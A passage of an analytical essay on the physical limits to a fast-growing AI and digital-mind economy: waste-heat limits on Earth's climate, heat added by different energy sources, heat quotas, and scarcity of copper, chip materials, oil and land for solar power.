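Because ems need so much cooling, Hanson predicts that their cities will lie by the sea and nearer the poles, and suggests that the first might be in Norway, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book. Norway has plenty of cold water. In Drammen, a town of 65,000 people, heat pumps warm most buildings using heat from fjord water at 8 °C, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Norwegian city's district heating system uses cold water as source* (2015). A fjord would not suit a very large city, though, because many fjords have a shallow sill at the mouth that slows their exchange of water with the open sea.

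The case for building the city by the sea is stronger than the case for building it near the poles, because a cold climate helps less the hotter the hardware can run. If water can leave the city at no more than 45 °C, sea water that starts at 8 °C can absorb 2.5 times as much heat as sea water that starts at 30 °C. If the water leaves at 95 °C, as Hanson proposes, the colder sea water can absorb only 1.3 times as much.

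Norway is also far from the strongest sunlight, and long power lines greatly increase the energy payback time of Binder's solar design. A solar-powered city might be better placed in a desert beside a cold sea than in Norway or an inland desert. The coasts of northern Chile and Namibia have strong sunshine and cold offshore currents.

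## How much waste heat can the Earth shed?

The 700-terawatt city half full of Blackwell racks would noticeably warm the whole planet, because the Earth can only radiate the extra heat by getting hotter. The waste-heat limit is the power use at which this warming reaches a level defined as unacceptable. It depends equally on how strongly the climate responds and where the energy comes from.

### How much does added heat warm the Earth?

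Averaged over day, night and the whole globe, 341 watts of sunlight reach each square metre at the top of the atmosphere. The Earth reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the rest, about 240 watts. In a steady climate, it radiates the same amount back into space.

Humanity's 20 terawatts, spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, add 0.04 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, compare this with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air, so waste heat plays very little part in today's global warming. To find out what larger amounts would do, they balance the energy coming in against the energy going out:

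F + Q = τσT⁴

Here F is the absorbed sunlight, Q is the waste heat, T is the surface temperature, and τ is the fraction of the surface's radiation that in effect escapes through the greenhouse gases. If the temperature was T₀ before anyone added heat, it becomes

T = T₀ × (1 + Q/F)^(1/4)

For small amounts of heat, the warming is close to T₀ × Q / 4F. With T₀ at 288 K (15 °C) and F at 238 watts per square metre, each extra watt per square metre warms the surface by 0.30 K.

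Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, use a similar formula, from a model with separate layers for the surface and the atmosphere:

warming = 114 K × (added heat / incoming sunlight)

Human energy use in 2017 was 0.011% of incoming sunlight, enough to warm the Earth by 0.012 K. Incoming sunlight totals 174 petawatts (a petawatt is 1,000 terawatts), so a warming of 1 K would take 1.5 petawatts, or 76 times the baseline. Hein and Rudelle tried other versions of the model, with constants from 122 to 154 K. With the highest constant, 1.1 petawatts would be enough to cause 1 K of warming.

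These formulas leave out climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that, after feedbacks, each square metre of the Earth loses about 1.2 watts more for each degree of warming, compared with 3 watts in Hein and Rudelle's formula. Multiplying 1.2 watts by the Earth's area gives 0.6 petawatts for 1 K of warming, which is only 30 times the baseline. Because the feedbacks are uncertain, anything from 0.5 to 0.8 petawatts is plausible.

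The lower figure is the better guide. Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against a climate model's simulation of the United States and western Europe in 2100, with waste heat of 1.2 watts per square metre in those regions. The formula gave 0.36 K of warming and the climate model 0.44 to 0.54 K, which they consider good agreement. But the formula assumes that the whole globe receives the same heat. Because winds carry heat out of a region, the formula should overestimate regional warming, yet it gave less warming than the climate model.

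The 700-terawatt city would thus warm the Earth by about 0.5 K without feedbacks and 1.2 K with them.

### How much warming would be too much?

People cool themselves by sweating, which stops working when the air is too hot and humid. The usual measure of this combined heat and humidity is the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Several hours at a wet-bulb temperature above 35 °C can kill even a healthy person resting in the shade. A 2010 study by Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber found that some regions would start to pass this limit if the world warmed by about 7 K, and that at 12 K most places where people now live would.

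Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, calculated that 12 petawatts of non-solar power would warm the Earth by 7 K and 22 petawatts would warm it by 12 K, not counting feedbacks. Balbi and Lingam use a stricter threshold of 6 K, because simulations of food webs suggest that rapid warming of that size could cause global biodiversity to collapse.

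The last column of the table applies the rate of 0.6 petawatts per degree. Its figures for larger amounts of warming are only rough, since feedbacks may strengthen as the planet heats.

| Warming | Consequence | Added heat, no feedbacks | Added heat, with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | About as much again as the world warmed by the late 2010s | 1.5 PW | 0.6 PW |
| 6 K | Possible collapse of biodiversity | 10 PW | 3.6 PW |
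| 7 K | Lethal heat in some regions | 12 PW | 4.2 PW |
| 12 K | Lethal heat where most people live | 22 PW | 7.2 PW |

The more greenhouse gases warm the Earth, the less waste heat an economy can release before the planet gets too hot. Hein and Rudelle assume that economic growth would stop at 7 K above pre-industrial temperatures, and that greenhouse gases will account for 2 to 5 K of that. Waste heat could then cause only another 2 to 5 K. That much warming would take 3 to 7.6 petawatts by their formula, or 1.2 to 3 petawatts with climate feedbacks included. Cutting carbon emissions now, so that greenhouse gases cause 2 K of warming instead of 5 K, would therefore let a later economy use more than twice as much power.

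### Where the Earth stops being able to cool itself

So far, a hotter Earth has always radiated more heat. Goldblatt and Watson (2012) explain in *The Runaway Greenhouse* why this eventually stops. Infrared radiation escapes to space from the height at which the water vapour above is thin enough to let it through. In a very hot, humid atmosphere, the temperature at that height hardly changes as the surface warms. More water evaporates, but it only adds vapour below that height. The heat loss levels off while the surface keeps getting hotter.

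If the Earth took in more heat than this maximum, it would keep warming until the oceans had evaporated and the surface had reached about 1,400 kelvin. At that temperature the ground glows in the near-infrared, which water vapour lets through. Evaporating the oceans would take about 20,000 years if the excess were 10 watts per square metre, but the surface would become unlivable within decades.

Several groups have calculated the maximum heat a planet can radiate to space through an atmosphere full of steam. *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) lists results of 276 and 293 watts per square metre, and Goldblatt and Watson list older ones of 290 and 310. Waste heat counts towards this maximum just as absorbed sunlight does. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) makes the same point about planets heated from the inside by tides, which must radiate all of that heat however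 reflective they are. If the maximum is 282 watts per square metre, the Earth, which already radiates 240, could radiate about 42 more, or 21 petawatts over its whole surface.

The real atmosphere has dry regions as well as humid ones. Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, simulated a warming Earth in three dimensions. In their model, dry air sinking over the subtropics let out more heat than saturated air can, while clouds increased the warming. The simulated climate had no stable state once average sunlight exceeded 375 watts per square metre, 34 more than today.

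If the Earth absorbed 70% to 80% of those 34 watts, 12 to 14 petawatts of waste heat would have the same effect. This is lower than 21 petawatts because a hot Earth with little ice also absorbs more ordinary sunlight, which leaves less room for waste heat. The threshold is higher in other climate models. A reasonable estimate of the hard limit on added heat is about 12 to 21 petawatts, or 600 to 1,000 times the baseline. If so, Mullan and Haqq-Misra's 22 petawatts for 12 K of warming would be too much for any stable climate.

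Nachtrieb and Smith arrive at a far higher limit. Their "Kelvin Limit" is the point at which waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C. By their equations, this would take about 440 petawatts, 2.5 times all the sunlight that reaches the planet. They deliberately leave out climate change. They also start from 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the Earth appears to radiate when seen from space, although its surface is already at 288 kelvin. Starting from 288 would halve the limit to 220 petawatts, still more than ten times what a moist atmosphere can let out.

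Some liquid ocean would remain until the surface reached 374 °C, well above the usual boiling point of 100 °C, because evaporated water would raise the air pressure and with it the boiling point, as Goldblatt and Watson note. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, points out that people would die long before the oceans boiled away, and treats Nachtrieb and Smith's date, 67 years away at 15% growth, as an upper bound. At that rate, growing from 12 to 440 petawatts would take about 24 years.

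Balbi and Lingam's highest threshold has a similar problem. It is set at about 330 K, or 42 K of warming, where a planet may start losing its water to space. Their temperature formula gives 88 petawatts of waste heat for this much warming, which would require the Earth to radiate 410 watts per square metre. They also report a maximum power of roughly 0.3 to 1 petawatt for any civilisation on an Earth-like planet, but their equation for it yields about 500 petawatts. Their 6 K threshold is much more useful than either the 42 K threshold or the maximum power.

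### Why the source of the energy matters

The energy in coal, uranium and fusion fuel would otherwise have stayed stored, so all the heat they release is new. Power stations turn only part of that heat into electricity. A fission plant that converts a third of it adds three joules of heat to the Earth for each joule of electricity, and a fusion plant that converted 40% would add 2.5. Power beamed down from solar panels in orbit also adds new heat, since most of that sunlight would have missed the Earth. If the receiver on the ground turned 85% of the beam into electricity, each joule delivered would add about 1.2 joules of heat.

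Panels on the ground mostly collect sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. Hein and Rudelle therefore count their heat as zero, and Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call computing on solar or wind power "thermodynamically safe". But panels are dark, and they absorb some light that the ground would have reflected. If the ground reflects a fraction a_g of the sunlight, the panel reflects a_p, and a fraction e of the sunlight arrives at the user as electricity, then

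extra heat per joule of electricity = (a_g − a_p) / e

In measurements, bright desert sand typically reflects about 40% of sunlight, ordinary land 20%, open sea 6%, and solar panels 5% to 10%. The table assumes panels that reflect 8% and deliver 20% of the sunlight as electricity, the same share as in Binder's design.

| Source of electricity | Heat added per joule of electricity |
|---|---|
| Fission | 3 J |
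| Fusion | 2.5 J |
| Solar panels on bright desert | 1.6 J |
| Power beamed from orbit | 1.2 J |
| Solar panels on ordinary land | 0.6 J |
| Solar panels floating on open sea | About 0 J |

The air absorbs some of the light that bright sand reflects before it reaches space, so the true figures for panels on land are probably a little lower. Even so, the sunniest deserts are the worst place for solar panels in terms of global warming, and desert solar might heat the Earth more than power beamed from orbit. Panels that delivered 40% of the sunlight as electricity would lower the desert figure to 0.8 joules. Reflecting the infrared light that silicon cannot use, about a fifth of the energy in sunlight, could also reduce the heating.

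Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculated how far an economy could grow on solar power alone. Panels covering 40% of the planet would supply 69 petawatts and warm it by 12 K, the same warming that 22 petawatts of heat from a source such as fusion would cause. They assumed that the panels turn all the sunlight into useful power. At 20% efficiency, the same area would supply only 14 petawatts for the same warming. Fusion plants that released 22 petawatts of heat would supply about 9 petawatts of electricity, so solar power would still have an advantage, but a much smaller one.

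Whether Shulman's million watts per person is realistic also depends on the energy source. The total would be 8 petawatts, which as new heat would warm the Earth by about 5 K without feedbacks and 13 K with them, far too much for most people and animals. But Shulman pointed out that most sunlight falls on the oceans, and suggested floating solar platforms. Panels on dark water could supply the same power with almost no direct warming, if the economy could cover enough sea with them.

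### Could a fast economy outrun its own warming?

The Earth takes time to warm because the oceans absorb so much heat. Wind stirs roughly the top 100 metres of the sea, and warming that layer by 1 K takes about 410 million joules per square metre. An economy that released 20 petawatts of new heat would add 39 watts to each square metre of the Earth's surface, or 1.2 billion joules a year. At first, that would warm the layer by 3 K a year.

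The warming at any moment is therefore less than the current power use will eventually cause, and the gap widens as growth speeds up. If power grows exponentially at rate g, the share of the eventual warming that has already happened is

share = λ / (λ + gC)

where λ is the extra heat the Earth loses per degree of warming (1.2 watts per square metre) and C is the heat needed to warm the ocean layer by one degree. The table applies this to an economy that has just reached 4.2 petawatts of added heat, enough to warm the Earth by 7 K in the end.

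| Growth of power use | Share of warming that has appeared | Warming so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% a year, as in 2025 | 88% | 6 K |
| Doubling every year | 12% | 0.8 K |
| Doubling every month | 1% | 0.08 K |

An economy that doubled its power every month would pass the 7 K threshold when the ocean had warmed by only 0.08 K, less than the natural year-to-year variation. A month later, its heat output would have doubled again. Air over land responds faster than the sea, and the cities would be very hot, but the global average temperature would give almost no warning.

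Waiting for thermometers to confirm the problem would be dangerous, but a society would not have to wait. Utilities already meter how much power people use, and anyone who also knows the source of that power can calculate the eventual warming in advance. The uncertainty comes mainly from climate feedbacks.

Warming from waste heat is also much easier to reverse than warming from carbon dioxide. Hein and Rudelle cite estimates that greenhouse warming persists for at least 1,000 years after emissions stop. If an economy switched off its power stations, it would stop adding heat within minutes, and the upper ocean would lose most of its extra warmth over a decade or two. A short overshoot might therefore do limited damage if somebody were able and willing to turn the power off.

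### Can engineers raise the limit?

The 80,000 Hours introduction to the Shulman interview calls waste heat the physical limit on Earth that is "toughest to engineer your way out of". Shulman said that enough nuclear power plants would eventually boil the oceans. But there are several ways to raise the limit, and one could raise it a lot.

The most effective way to make room for more waste heat is to reflect sunlight. Blocking 1% of it would cut the heat that the Earth absorbs by 2.4 watts per square metre, which makes room for 1.2 petawatts of waste heat. Hein and Rudelle cite an estimate that space mirrors with a mass of around 10 million tonnes could block 2%. That would make room for 2.4 petawatts, or 120 times the baseline. Their equation gives 3.5 petawatts because it includes sunlight that the Earth would have reflected anyway. Ten million tonnes is far more than all rockets have launched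 so far, but the world makes nearly 200 times that much steel every year.

Goldblatt and Watson doubt that such schemes could protect the Earth for long. Reflective particles soon fall out of the stratosphere, and sunshades in space might need too much maintenance. They were considering a brightening Sun, which would require shade for hundreds of millions of years. An industrial economy hundreds of times larger than today's could probably keep replacing its sunshades as long as it didn't collapse. If the shade failed, the economy would have to cut its power use quickly.

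The drawbacks of shading grow with its size. Offsetting 20 petawatts of waste heat would require blocking a sixth of all sunlight, which would reduce harvests and the output of every solar farm. Blocking all sunlight would let the Earth shed about 122 petawatts of waste heat at today's temperature, but the planet would be dark and heated entirely by machines.

Removing carbon dioxide from the air would also help the Earth shed heat. Halving its concentration would let the Earth lose about 4 more watts per square metre, enough to offset 2 petawatts of waste heat. An economy could halve it only about once, because many plants grow poorly when carbon dioxide is scarce.

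Hot radiators might help the Earth shed more waste heat. Water vapour blocks much of the infrared from a cool surface, but a surface at 1,400 kelvin radiates 218,000 watts per square metre at wavelengths that pass through more easily. If half of this escaped to space, radiators covering 184,000 square kilometres, somewhat less than the area of Great Britain, could shed 20 petawatts.

But computers release their heat at less than 100 °C, so heat pumps would have to raise it to the radiators' temperature. Even a perfect heat pump would need three joules of work to raise one joule of heat from 350 kelvin to 1,400 kelvin. The radiators would then have to shed four joules instead of one, and the economy would need four times as much power to do the same computing. Hot radiators could help only with processes that already run very hot, such as some furnaces.

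The air is fairly transparent to infrared with wavelengths between 8 and 13 micrometres. Without heat pumps, radiators can get no hotter than the chips they cool, which can tolerate about 350 kelvin. A black surface at that temperature emits roughly 145 watts per square metre more in that band than warm ground does. Shedding 20 petawatts this way would take almost 140 million square kilometres of radiators under perfectly clear air, nearly as much as the Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land.

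Some societies might accept a hotter planet. Mullan and Haqq-Misra consider people living in sealed, air-conditioned habitats, which could let a civilisation use as much as 173 petawatts if it collected all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Digital minds don't need a pleasant climate, so they might find this option attractive, but they would still have to stay below the runaway limit. Collecting all the sunlight and using it on Earth would add the 30% that the planet now reflects, about 52 petawatts, which is well above the limit of 12 to 21 petawatts. Air conditioners would not prevent a runaway, and would add some heat of their own. The computers would also become harder to cool as the sea and air warmed.

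To keep the Earth habitable, people would therefore have to limit new heat to a few petawatts, get most of their power from panels on dark surfaces, or shade the planet. Otherwise, further growth would have to happen in space. Shulman suggests moving computing there first because its products are only information.

### Who would get to release the heat?

A country that runs more power plants gets all of their output, but the warming spreads over the whole world, so every country has a reason to release more heat than would be best for everyone. Shulman compares this to climate change and suggests that governments could share out quotas or tradable credits for heat. They might divide these by population, roughly equally among states, by past contribution to the economy, or by some mixture.

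He brought this up in a discussion of inequality. If land were the scarce resource, Australia and Canada, with two or three people per square kilometre, would have over a thousand times as much per person as Singapore, which has about 8,000. Heat quotas based on population would remove that advantage. If the world agreed to allow 1 K of warming, which would take 0.6 petawatts of heat with feedbacks included, each of 8 billion people would have a quota of 75 kilowatts, 30 times what the average person uses now. Singapore's share would be 600 watts per square metre of its land, three times the average sunlight at a good solar site, so it would probably sell some of its quota or release the heat elsewhere.

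The rules would have to count added heat rather than electricity. A solar platform on the open sea would then need almost no quota, while a fission plant with the same output would need three joules of quota for every joule of electricity it sold. That would push investors towards the sources that warm the Earth least. Zhu and Zhu similarly suggest comparing the heat that AI produces with the heat it saves by making the rest of society more efficient. This would make sense today but could not support much growth, because even if AI eliminated all the heat that people now release, it would free only 20 terawatts, about a thirtieth of the allowance for 1 K.

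Inspectors could probably enforce quotas, since satellites can detect large heat sources and power stations are hard to hide. Getting countries to agree would be harder. Shulman argues elsewhere in the interview that governments will be reluctant to slow their growth if they fear rivals will gain a decisive military advantage, and that holding back would take an agreement among all the great powers. Heat quotas would face the same problem. If power doubled every year, negotiators who started when added heat reached 0.6 petawatts would have a little under three years before it reached the 7 K threshold.

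## Would minerals or land run out?

Machines contain metal, so an economy that keeps doubling its machines needs more and more metal. How soon ore might run short depends on what counts as ore. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) defines a resource as any natural concentration of a material that people can extract economically now or might be able to later. Reserves are the part that a mine could extract at a profit today. Companies have little reason to confirm more ore than their business needs, so the USGS compares reserves to a working inventory.

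Reserves can therefore grow while people mine them. World copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Mines have since produced 712 million tonnes, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million. Estimates of the world's total copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, grew too. Geologists put this total at 1.6 billion tonnes in 1970. In *Copper*, Flanagan (2026) gives 1.5 billion tonnes in identified deposits and another 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones.

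This history is a good reason to distrust forecasts that divide a metal's reserves by annual production to predict the year it will run out. But it took half a century of exploration, and an economy that doubled every year would need new deposits much faster.

### Copper and the mineralogical barrier

Among the metals that industry uses in bulk, copper is the likeliest to become a problem. The average grade of copper ore, meaning the share of it that is metal, has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. At 0.5%, a mine has to dig up and crush 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. If the grade halves, it needs twice as much rock and roughly twice as many trucks and mills:

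mining capital per tonne of metal ∝ 1 / grade

Smelting costs hardly change as ore grades fall, because mills first turn any ore into a concentrate of about 30% copper. Binder cites a study of 34 metals in which energy use over the whole supply chain rose more slowly than this formula implies. Binder also cites a study in which energy use for mining and milling alone rose faster than the formula implies, since poorer ores need finer grinding.

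People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper so far, and nearly all of it is still in use. If an economy twice as large needs twice as much copper, miners have to extract another 800 million tonnes. Binder used estimates of how much copper exists at each grade to work out how poor the ore would get.

| Size of the economy | New copper needed | Grade of the poorest ore mined | Mining capital per tonne |
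|---|---|---|---|
| Today | – | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.8 billion tonnes | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 3.2 billion tonnes | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 7.2 billion tonnes | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

The last row is doubtful, as Binder acknowledges. Ordinary milling stops being practical at about 0.2%, and 7.2 billion tonnes is more than all the discovered and undiscovered copper in Flanagan's estimates. If copper use grew as fast as the economy, those resources would run out when the economy reached about seven times its present size, or after 2.8 doublings.

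Geologists call the next limit the mineralogical barrier. Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that scarce metals occur in two different forms. In ore, copper forms grains of its own minerals, which a mill can separate from crushed rock by floating them on bubbles. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of common minerals and can be extracted only by breaking down the whole rock chemically. Skinner thought that little copper lies between these two forms. The barrier is probably at a grade of about 0.1%, and crossing it would multiply the energy needed by an estimated factor of 100 to 1,000.

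Producing a kilogram of copper now takes about 37 megajoules. If crossing the barrier multiplied all of that energy by 100 to 1,000, producing the current 23 million tonnes a year would take 2.7 to 27 terawatts, compared with a baseline of 20 terawatts. An economy with hundreds of terawatts could still produce some copper this way, but it would use other materials wherever they worked.

Aluminium can usually replace copper. It conducts 61% as well for the same cross-section and has less than a third of the density, so an aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section but weighs half as much. Aluminium takes about twice as much energy per kilogram to make, so the two cables take about the same energy to make. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times larger and heavier, which most factories could tolerate.

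Extracting minerals fast enough may be harder than finding enough of them. Doubling the world's copper in one year would take 35 times what mines produced in 2025, so the economy would first have to build many more mines. But it would not need to duplicate every current use of copper. Flanagan reports that 42% of the copper products used in the United States go into buildings and only 7% into industrial machinery. Some of the copper in buildings is for plumbing, which robots do not need.

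### Would poorer ores slow growth?

Iron and aluminium have no mineralogical barrier, because they are major ingredients of ordinary rock. Iron ore is 30% to 65% iron, so even the poorest ore is about half as rich as the best. Binder estimates that mining iron ore would take at most 1.4 times as much capital per tonne in an economy ten times larger. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and if bauxite, its usual ore, ran short, refiners could use clay. The main cost of producing aluminium is electricity, and smelting uses about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne.

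A few scarcer metals would cause more trouble:

- Nickel mining would need about 2.5 times as much capital per tonne in an economy five times larger. Nodules on the floor of one part of the Pacific hold 270 million tonnes of nickel, about twice the reserves on land, but no company has mined them commercially, and regulators have not settled the rules.
- Dysprosium, which helps strong magnets survive heat, occurs mixed with other rare earths. Miners would have to process 50 to 100 times as much rare-earth material as the dysprosium they wanted, and store or discard the rest. Ordinary ferrite magnets avoid the problem but store a tenth of the energy.
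- Iridium production is 7 to 8 tonnes a year. One kind of machine for making hydrogen uses 400 kilograms per gigawatt, so the entire supply would equip only about 19 gigawatts a year. An older kind needs none.

Binder raised the capital needed for mining in the input-output calculation, by a factor of two to three for copper, nickel, lead and zinc and 1.5 for iron. Before accounting for construction delays, the growth rate fell only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year, which lengthens the doubling time from 321 to 329 days.

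The effect is small because mining makes up about 4% of the supply chain behind new buildings and equipment, and little more than 1% of total US output. If mining needed twice as much capital, the whole supply chain would need about 4% more.

An economy can depend on a product that accounts for only a small share of its costs. According to the USGS, industries that rely on minerals produced $4.09 trillion in 2025, more than an eighth of the US economy. Binder's calculation still holds if metals cost two or three times as much, but it would fail for a metal that became unobtainable. If an input accounts for 0.4% of costs, doubling its price raises total costs by 0.4%, while a hundredfold increase raises them by about 40%. So the question for each scarce metal is whether engineers can replace it before its price rises that far.

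One reader of Binder's series raised this problem for gold and silver, which electronics firms use for contacts and wiring, and calculated that extracting today's output of both metals from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. That seems about right. Ordinary rock contains roughly 4 parts per billion of gold, so replacing the roughly 3,300 tonnes mined each year would require dissolving about 800 billion tonnes of rock. At $150 a tonne, this would cost around $120 trillion, about as much as the world produces in a year.

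However, nobody would need that much gold. Most gold becomes jewellery or bars, while electronics use about 270 tonnes a year. People own over 200,000 tonnes, which could supply about nine annual doublings of electronics use if they were willing to sell. Chip packagers have replaced much of their gold wire with copper. Silver is a more serious concern, because industry uses most of what mines produce and solar panels take a large share. But other materials can replace silver in many uses, and the contacts in Binder's minimal solar panel contain no silver.

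### Elements for a very large solar system

Binder also calculated how much of each element the minimal solar design would need. The table covers the version with batteries and 1,000-kilometre power lines. Its fourth column shows the reserves of each element divided by the amount needed per unit of power, assuming nobody uses the element for anything else.

| Element | Needed for 1 petawatt (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out | Main use |
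|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 3.1 | 0.19 or less | 60 TW | Light-absorbing crystals |
| Iodine | 91 | 6.3 | 70 TW | Light-absorbing crystals |
| Tin | 12 | 6 | 480 TW | Panels |
| Nickel | 259 | 140 | 540 TW | Batteries |
| Copper | 884 | 980 | 1,100 TW | Cables and converters |
| Iron | 27,500 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW | Batteries and towers |

Caesium and iodine would run out after fewer than two doublings of the baseline. Binder expects that panels could work without caesium, though they would need a different crystal from the one in the design. Iodine is much more plentiful in seawater, at about one tonne per 15 million tonnes of water. Extracting enough for 100 terawatts of panels would mean processing as much water as the world's rivers carry in three and a half years. Pumping it against one bar of pressure would use less than two days of the panels' output, so the filters would probably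 be a bigger problem than the energy.

Nickel and tin reserves would run out after nearly five doublings. Identified nickel resources, at 350 million tonnes or more, would last until about 1.4 petawatts. Going by the figures in the table, copper would become a constraint before panels covered most of the land, contrary to what Binder writes. Identified copper resources of 1.5 billion tonnes would be enough for 1.7 petawatts, less than a third of the 6 petawatts that Binder takes as the all-land case. Reaching 5.7 petawatts would take all the undiscovered copper as well. Engineers would have to switch to aluminium cables well before that point, which seems quite feasible.

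### Materials for chips

Computers need some materials that the rest of industry barely uses. Their geology is mostly reassuring, but their supply chains are not.

Gallium is used in lasers, radio chips and efficient power converters, though ordinary processors are mostly silicon. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) estimates that the world produced 900 tonnes in 2025, 99% of it in China. Nearly all gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite, which contains about 50 parts per million of it. The world mines around 450 million tonnes of bauxite a year, containing some 22,500 tonnes of gallium, so refiners recover only about 4%. If they could recover even half, production could rise twelvefold without any new mines. An economy that used aluminium in place of copper would mine more bauxite, which would make more gallium available.

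The danger to supply is political. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban a year later. The suspension lasts until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The United States imported about $15 million worth of gallium metal in 2025, a trivial sum for the chip industry, but buyers could not quickly replace China, which has 99% of the market, even by paying more.

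Helium cools equipment and provides an inert atmosphere in chip factories. Goodin (2026), in *Helium and Rare Gases*, puts world production at 190 million cubic metres in 2025 and identified resources at about 40 billion. Those resources would last 210 years at the present rate, but only about seven years if use doubled annually. Large users seldom recycle helium, although closed-loop systems are becoming more common. Helium that escapes mixes into the air, which contains 5 parts per million. The atmosphere holds about 500 times the identified resources, but extracting helium from air would take far more energy than extracting it from those resources.

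Most helium comes from natural gas wells, so an economy that switched to solar power would lose its cheapest source unless it kept the wells open or found more helium deposits without natural gas. Without that source, chip factories would have to recycle almost all their helium. They probably could, since they do not consume it chemically.

Supplies can fail quickly. The war with Iran has cut off about 30% of the world's helium, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Qatar normally produces a third of the world's helium, and Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz has blocked most of Qatar's exports. Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). In October the US Energy Department put helium on its list of critical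 materials, which makes more federal financing available to producers (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026).

Very pure quartz is scarce, and silicon makers need it for the crucibles in which they melt silicon, because any impurity can spoil the crystal. The purest natural quartz, above 99.999%, comes from around Spruce Pine in North Carolina, where two companies produce it. China announced a find of 35 million tonnes in 2025, but initial tests reached a purity of only 99.995% to 99.998% (Goodin 2026, *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*). The United States sells about 100,000 tonnes of high-purity quartz a year.

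Quartz is silicon dioxide, one of the most common substances on Earth, and only very pure quartz is scarce. Factories can grow quartz crystals for about $200 a kilogram, while natural quartz costs at most $12. Goodin writes that, because of the price, buyers rarely substitute grown quartz. But suppose a crucible weighs 60 kilograms and melts enough silicon for 1,000 wafers. Grown quartz would then cost $12 per wafer, while a finished wafer of advanced chips sells for about $20,000. A shortage would hurt solar panel makers far more than chipmakers, because solar wafers are cheap.

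Shortages of these materials seem unlikely to stop chip production permanently, but a sudden loss of any one of them could delay it for months or years. Such a delay would matter a great deal in an economy meant to double every year.

### Oil and recycling

Oil is a tighter constraint than any metal because people burn most of it. They have used about half of the 3.1 trillion barrels that present methods could recover. Binder estimates that building a second economy's worth of capital would take 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels, so the remaining oil is enough for one doubling. Growing the economy fivefold would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion barrels, more than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy had grown eight- to tenfold, and coal would last longer, if the effect on the climate were acceptable.

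Recycling cannot supply much of a fast-growing economy. If production doubles every D years and products last L years, the material in worn-out products, as a share of the material now needed, is

share = 2^(−L/D)

If material use doubled every year, even perfect recycling of products that last ten years could supply only a thousandth of the material needed, while products that last one year could supply half. Scrap provides about 30% of US copper, according to Flanagan, but more than four-fifths of that scrap is factory waste rather than old products.

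Recycling becomes essential once growth stops, particularly for a solar power system whose parts last only one year. At 1 petawatt, 884 million tonnes of copper in such a system would need replacing each year. If recyclers lost 5% of it, mines would have to supply 44 million tonnes a year, almost twice what they produce now. Owners would have good reason to switch to longer-lasting parts as growth slowed.

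### How much land would solar power take?

At a sunny site, Binder's panels average 40 watts per square metre, but batteries and 1,000-kilometre transmission lines lose about a third of that, leaving 26.5 watts. Today's solar farms deliver about 5 to 10 watts per square metre of site, partly because they have gaps between the rows of panels.

| Power | Area at 40 W/m² | Area with batteries and long lines | Land as large as the 40 W/m² area |
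|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 0.5 million km² | 0.75 million km² | Spain |
| 1 PW | 25 million km² | 38 million km² | North America |
| 6 PW | 150 million km² | 226 million km² | All the land on Earth |

The 6 petawatts in the last row is an upper bound. After losses in batteries and power lines, all the world's land would deliver about 4 petawatts, and less in practice, because much of it is cloudy or far from the equator.

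The computers need far less land than the solar panels that power them. If each gigawatt took 364 hectares, as at the Nebraska campuses, data centres using 20 terawatts would cover 73,000 square kilometres, about the size of Ireland. Their panels would cover at least seven times as much, so stacking the computers into one of Hanson's dense cities would save little land overall.

The next table shows roughly how much power each kind of land could supply after losses. It assumes good sunshine everywhere, so it overstates what forests and cropland could supply.

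| Kind of land | Area | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Desert and other bare ground | 28 million km² | 0.74 PW |
| of which the Sahara | 9 million km² | 0.24 PW |
| Pasture | 32 million km² | 0.85 PW |
| Cropland | 16 million km² | 0.42 PW |
| Forest | 40 million km² | 1.1 PW |

If builders used bare ground first, power could double about five times before panels had to displace farms or forests. Filling the deserts with panels would still harm wildlife and the people who live and graze animals there. At 1.6 joules of heat per joule of electricity, those panels would also add about 1.2 petawatts of heat, enough for 2 K of warming with feedbacks.

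However, builders would probably use land near their computers before the deserts, to avoid long power lines, and they could easily outbid farmers for it. A hectare that delivered 400 kilowatts would earn $35,000 a year even at one cent per kilowatt-hour, whereas the wheat from a hectare with an average yield sells for roughly $800. Conflict over food could therefore begin in some places after the first doubling or two, unless governments protected farmland.

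The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that area would deliver 80 kilowatts, enough for 570 digital minds at 140 watts each. People who depend on wages or small pensions could not compete with that many workers for the land that feeds them, though people who owned land or shares in the new industry could.

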